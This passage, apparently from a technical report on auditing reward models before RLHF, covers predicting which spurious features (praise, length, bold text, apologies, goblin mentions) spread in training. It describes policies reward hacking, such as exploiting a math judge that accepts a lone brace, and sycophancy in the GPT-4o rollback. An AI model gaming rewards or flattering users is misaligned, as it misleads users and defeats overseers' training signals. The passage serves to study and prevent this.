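If quality falls, the auditor can test weaker versions of the repair, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of the full correction. If one of them produces a better policy than the original reward model does, the full correction went too far. If none does, the repair is probably removing something useful, and the developers need a different one.

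### An invented audit record

The following record is invented. A developer plans to train an assistant to answer requests for everyday advice. The auditor ran paired tests on 1,000 prompts and also ran a 400-step GRPO pilot from the planned starting policy. The base rates and pilot results come from one response to each of 1,000 other prompts.

| | Praise for the question | Blank line after every sentence | Closing offer of more help |
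|---|---|---|---|
| Bias strength (95% interval) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.88 (0.70 to 1.06) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| Judge prefers the version with the feature | 21% | 8% | 49% |
| Base rate | 4% | 0% | 22% |
| Share after the pilot | 31% | 0% | 47% |
| Decision | Edit the reward head | Accept and monitor | Change the fine-tuning data |

The reward model strongly favors the blank lines, but the policy never wrote them. The developer adds a counter for them to the full run and will pause training if the share reaches 1%.

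The closing offer became more common even though it does not affect the reward model's score. The auditor reads the responses and finds that the starting policy's most complete answers usually end with an offer. The developer removes the offers from the fine-tuning examples and trains a new starting policy.

The praise calls for a repair. The auditor edits the reward head and runs three new pilots from the new starting policy:

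| Result after the pilot | Original reward model | Full edit | Half-strength edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the question | 30% | 5% | 9% |
| Unsupported confidence | 12% | 21% | 13% |
| Closing offer of more help | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Blank line after every sentence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average length in words | 240 | 228 | 236 |
| Quality (1–10) | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

The full edit nearly eliminates the praise but makes the policy overconfident. The half-strength edit avoids most of that overconfidence and gives the best quality. On new prompts, the bias toward praise still has a strength of 0.30, and a fresh automated search finds no new biases. The auditor approves the half-strength edit, provided the developer monitors praise and unsupported confidence every 50 steps and pauses the full run if either exceeds 15%.

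## Comparing inspection findings with the outcome of full training

An inspection is useful if the features it flags would spread in training and it misses few others that would. Checking this requires a full training run and a record of what the auditor expected beforehand, and such records are rare. Most of the evidence comes from studies that measured a reward model and a trained policy for some other purpose, and from two problems that OpenAI explained after releasing the affected models.

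### How to score an inspection

Before training, the auditor writes a ranked list of the features they expect to spread, along with the prompts for measuring them and the increase that will count as spreading. After training, a second team that hasn't seen the list compares responses from before and after and looks for anything that became more common. A feature is a hit if it was on the list and spread, a miss if it spread without being on the list, and a false alarm if it was on the list but didn't spread.

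Suppose the auditor lists ten features, four of which spread during full training, and the second team finds two more that spread but were not on the list. That makes four hits, six false alarms and two misses, so 40% of the warnings were right and the list covered two thirds of the features that spread. The ranking also matters, because developers may only have time to repair the first few features.

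The second team is needed to count the misses, because a search limited to the list will find only what is on it. The training run also has to use the reward model as the auditor inspected it. If developers fix the listed features first, a prevented problem looks the same as a false alarm. Finally, the list should predict the outcome better than a standard guess that anyone could make without inspecting the reward model, such as that responses will get longer and use more bold text.

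No published study appears to have done all this with a reward model trained on preferences. SimHack, by Deng and colleagues, forecasts when a policy will adopt a known loophole, and PoEM forecasts how much reward a policy will gain. The GRPO runs with BiasReducer come closer because the researchers chose candidate features in advance, but they didn't predict which ones would spread.

### The closest test

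Lyu and colleagues recorded forecasts before training, though their reward was a language model judge. They scored each pattern by the number of accepted exploits they expected per training step. If the policy writes a pattern in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, a step with 256 responses should contain about six accepted exploits.

This score identified the first exploit in every main run that had one, as described in the section on pilot runs. Before ten more runs, the researchers predicted which pattern would win, and they were right in nine. For six of the ten, they had chosen the patterns so that a prediction based only on the judge's acceptance rate, or only on the policy's base rate, would be wrong. In all nine runs they predicted correctly, the exploit also began within the range of steps they had forecast.

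In the one case where the prediction failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's responses overall. Writing the pattern therefore earned little more reward than answering as usual, and the policy learned the third-ranked pattern instead.

The forecasts work less well as a list of warnings. On hard problems, 24 patterns scored at least 1.92, the lowest score at which any pattern spread in the main runs. Fourteen of them spread and ten didn't, mostly because a higher-scoring pattern took over the same run first. On easy problems, patterns with scores as high as 9.4 never spread. A cutoff of 1.92 would also have missed a pattern in each of three additional runs that scored between 0.89 and 1.46 at the start but had replaced the first pattern to take over by the end of training.

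The runs also can't show how many features an inspection would miss, because the researchers counted only 14 known patterns and wouldn't have counted a fifteenth as a miss if a policy had learned it.

### Length in early RLHF

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which the previous section discussed for its attempt to balance preference data by length, measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer responses. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, then grouped the responses from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide. Because responses in the same band are nearly equal in length, length can explain little if any of an increase in reward within a band.

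Suppose short responses earn an average reward of 1 and long ones 2, and 80% of responses are short before training. The overall average is then 1.2. After training, only 20% are short and the average for each group has risen by 0.1, so the overall average is 1.9. Only 0.1 of the 0.7 gain, or 14%, came from something other than length.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not explained by length |
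|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions with long answers) | 100 → 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD (synthetic conversations) | 59 → 94 | 27.2% |

The figures for WebGPT and Stack are rough because few bands contained many responses from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the shares were 15.1% and 56.5%. The researchers also trained policies with a reward for length alone. Language model judges preferred these policies to the starting policies in 56% to 64% of comparisons, almost the same as the 58% to 63% for policies trained on the real reward models.

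Longer answers can be more informative, so not all of this is reward hacking. But the study makes it possible to check whether a simple inspection would have predicted the change in length. For each reward model, the researchers measured the average correlation between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt. They also trained several variants of each reward model and reported the length of most of the resulting policies' responses:

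| Dataset (tokens before PPO) | Reward model | Correlation with length | Tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (100) | Standard | 0.72 | 230 |
| | Trained on low-confidence pairs | 0.67 | 141 |
| | Trained with random extra pairs | 0.35 | 139 |
| Stack (203) | Standard | 0.55 | 257 |
| | Trained with random extra pairs | 0.37 | 256 |
| | Trained on low-confidence pairs | 0.31 | 244 |
| | Balanced by length | −0.09 | 148 |
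| RLCD (59) | Standard | 0.67 | 94 |
| | Balanced by length | 0.62 | 82 |
| | Trained on low-confidence pairs | 0.57 | 97 |
| | Trained with random extra pairs | 0.43 | 112 |

The sign of the correlation matches the direction of the change in response length in all 11 cases. This is weaker evidence for the inspection than it seems, because a guess that responses always get longer would have been right in ten. The inspection improves on that guess only for the balanced Stack model, the only one with a negative correlation and the only one whose policy gave shorter responses.

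Predicting the size of the change is harder. On WebGPT and Stack, reward models with higher correlations between reward and length always led to longer responses. On RLCD the order was nearly reversed (rank correlation −0.8), and the reward model with the weakest correlation led to the longest responses. This may be because the first change in the policy is determined by the covariance, which, unlike the correlation, depends on how widely the rewards and lengths vary.

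### Sycophancy, with mixed results

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, started from the preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choices. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

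No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but training can make a model produce a feature regularly even when the preference for it is that small.

The researchers then optimized responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2, with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. As the optimization got stronger, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest that the reward model favors several other things besides sycophancy. Truthfulness was among the features that people also favored in their choices. In a second best-of-n test, the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation given to the reward model. This led to more truthful responses being selected, so more truthful options had been available than those chosen with the original reward model.

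A forecast of "more sycophancy" is too broad to score as a hit or a false alarm here. The study's tests cover different behaviors, including praising a poem because the user likes it, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. A usable forecast would have to list these separately. The link between inspection and outcome is also indirect, because the reward model for Claude 2 learned from more than the data the researchers analyzed.

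### Planted formatting and an exploited apology

Zhang and colleagues knew which features to look for because they had planted them. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one was preferred. When list pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's win rate for lists in a paired test rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of bold pairs raised the win rate for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

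Most of the policy training used a reward model with both biases, whose training data included 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. The table shows how often the policies used each format. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses in each round, and the reward model picks the best and worst for the next round of training. Ordinary DPO here means a single round.

| Policy | Bold text | Lists |
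|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Iterative DPO by another group, unaltered reward model | 41.5% | 48.7% |

Both planted biases spread, including the one toward bold text, which the starting policy hardly ever used. Iterative DPO also raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 10.2% to 33.1%, so a developer watching only that score would have seen no sign of the biases. Best-of-n had a similar but smaller effect on a different starting model. Going from 1 to 256 samples raised the share of responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

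The last row of the table is a reason for caution. Another group had trained the same starting model with a different reward model, whose training data contained no planted pairs, and its policy used even more bold text. Zhang and colleagues didn't report results for PPO or iterative DPO from this starting model with their clean reward model, so it is unclear how much of the increase the planted pairs caused.

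They did use the clean reward model for best-of-n and for ordinary DPO on the other starting model, and the paired test failed to predict the result. Its 51% win rate for lists would have convinced most auditors that the reward model had no preference about them, but lists became more common in both experiments. The starting model's better answers may have contained more lists, or the reward model may have preferred lists by wider margins than it preferred the alternatives, and a win rate can't detect either.

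*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologizing to get those scores until training collapsed. The paper covers this case in a single figure and doesn't report how often the policy apologized before training or the steps by which the habit developed, so the case can't be used to predict how fast such a habit spreads.

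A paired test could have caught it by adding "I'm sorry" to good answers that needed no apology. The auditor would first have had to suspect apologies, but a list of features that separate chosen from rejected responses could have pointed to them. *UNMASK* found that apologetic refusals always marked the preferred response in the safety prompts of RewardBench 2. If the training data had a similar pattern, apologies would have been near the top of the list. It would then be important to test them outside the safety prompts, where an apology has no use.

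### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins through several releases. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar with them, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

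The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's instructions were for the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a per-response rate about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. Like a win rate, this figure doesn't measure how much higher the reward was. The model had also written the responses naturally, so they could have differed in other ways, which makes the comparison weaker evidence than a test with edited pairs. It was still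 enough to pick one reward out of several.

The training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks later training helped spread the habit, because developers reused model-written responses as fine-tuning examples. Many of those in GPT-5.5's data mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress the habit.

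*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports a similar transfer. Beigi and colleagues trained a policy to game a reward for code, and it also became more sycophantic, although its training did not directly reward sycophancy.

Testing for goblins was easy once somebody suspected them. The hard part of an inspection before training would have been identifying the word to test. An automated search could have suggested it, but only if the sampled responses mentioned creatures often enough for a language model to detect the pattern. If one Nerdy response in 1,000 mentioned a goblin, a sample of 600 responses would have had a 45% chance of including at least one. OpenAI gives relative increases rather than base rates, so nobody outside the company can calculate the real odds.

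The search might also have discarded the feature, because a judge comparing two answers could reasonably prefer the one with a "little goblin" in it, especially for a personality meant to be playful. OpenAI says a single goblin could be charming. The problem is the repetition across thousands of answers, which neither a paired test nor a judge that reads one pair at a time can measure.

A pilot run had a better chance, because an auditor can count every word before and after training without knowing which ones to look for. The auditor would have needed to include the Nerdy prompt in the pilot and then also check responses without it. The second check takes foresight, since it would have seemed natural to test a reward for one personality only on that personality. Even then, a pilot of the reward alone would not have covered the later stage in which goblins entered the fine-tuning data.

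### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it, because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company calls this an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison run without the new signal, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

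Adding a reward can cause this even if the main reward doesn't change. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward subtracts 0.3 for a flattering response and the user-feedback reward adds 0.6. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and the feedback reward has the rest, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.21. If the main reward's weight falls to 60%, flattery raises the combined reward by 0.06. The sign changes once the feedback reward has more than a third of the weight, but an auditor who inspected only the main reward would have found only the penalty.

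OpenAI's checks missed the problem for different reasons:

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | None of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | It relied on approval, which flattery can raise |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results |

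A paired test on the combined reward is the least demanding inspection that might have caught this. The auditor wouldn't have had to discover the feature first, because OpenAI had already discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it. The auditor would still have needed to know the final weights of the reward signals and what kind of conversation to test. Questions with a mistaken suggestion about a fact, like those Fein and colleagues used, wouldn't necessarily reveal a reward for encouraging someone's anger. OpenAI says it hadn't focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so its auditors might well have left out prompts asking for it.

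Choosing the standard would have been just as important. The combined reward was working when measured against what users liked in the short term. A pilot run judged by more user ratings would have had the same weakness. The pilot would have needed an evaluator with explicit instructions about when a response should disagree, or people willing to read the conversations and act on a sense that something was off.

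### Benchmark accuracy and policy quality

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, or how often it ranks the better response first. A model can score highly and still have many spurious features. Skywork-V2-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2 when Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy confirmed ten biases in it.

Removing a bias may not change the score much either. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model normally and another with a method that discourages reliance on bold text and lists. The table gives their win rates in paired tests and their accuracy on three categories of RewardBench:

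| Reward model | Bold wins | Lists win | Chat | Hard chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% |
| Debiased | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% |

The last three columns alone give little reason to prefer either model. (Accuracy on the fourth category, reasoning, rose from 85.1% to 89.7%.) These scores couldn't measure the bias directly because the researchers had removed the benchmark pairs in which only one response had the formatting. Such pairs were uncommon to begin with, and only about 1.4% of the chat pairs had bold text in just one response.

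The more accurate of two reward sources can be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge fine-tuned to check math answers with the model it came from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems, while the original model did so on 13%. The same three starting policies were trained against each judge on the same hard problems, and they learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in one. The accuracy test could not detect this weakness because ordinary answers don't include lone braces.

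Accuracy also leaves out how far apart the rewards are. The covariance formula for a feature applies equally to the true reward $r^*$. Its average under the policy starts to rise at the rate

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r^*, r) = \rho\,\sigma_{r^*}\,\sigma_r$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the true and learned rewards, and the two $\sigma$s are their standard deviations over the policy's responses to a prompt. Suppose one reward model has a perfect correlation but a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1. At the same $\beta$, the second improves the policy six times as fast at first. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a related result for policy training by gradient steps: even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives that policy's responses nearly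 equal rewards. GRPO recipes that divide by the standard deviation of each group largely remove this difference in scale, though not the effect of a low correlation.

The runs by Singhal and colleagues allow a small check of accuracy against outcomes. These are the four reward models for technical questions. The last column shows how often language model judges preferred each policy to the one trained on the standard reward model, so 50% means equal quality:

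| Reward model | Accuracy | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with random extra pairs | 72.6% | 58% |
| Standard | 70.0% | 50% |
| Balanced by length | 61.9% | 57% |
| Trained on low-confidence pairs | 59.5% | 44% |

Balancing the data lowered the reward model's accuracy by eight points but produced a better policy. A possible bias among the judges toward long answers can't explain this result, because the balanced model's policy produced much shorter ones. On the synthetic conversations, two reward models, each with 80% accuracy, produced policies with win rates of 50% and 44%.

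Accuracy was still somewhat informative. In all three datasets, among the reward models that yielded a policy, the least accurate one produced the worst policy or tied for the worst. With so few models this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with using benchmarks to reject poor reward models before spending time inspecting them. A pilot run with each reward model on the planned policy is a better way to choose between two good ones.
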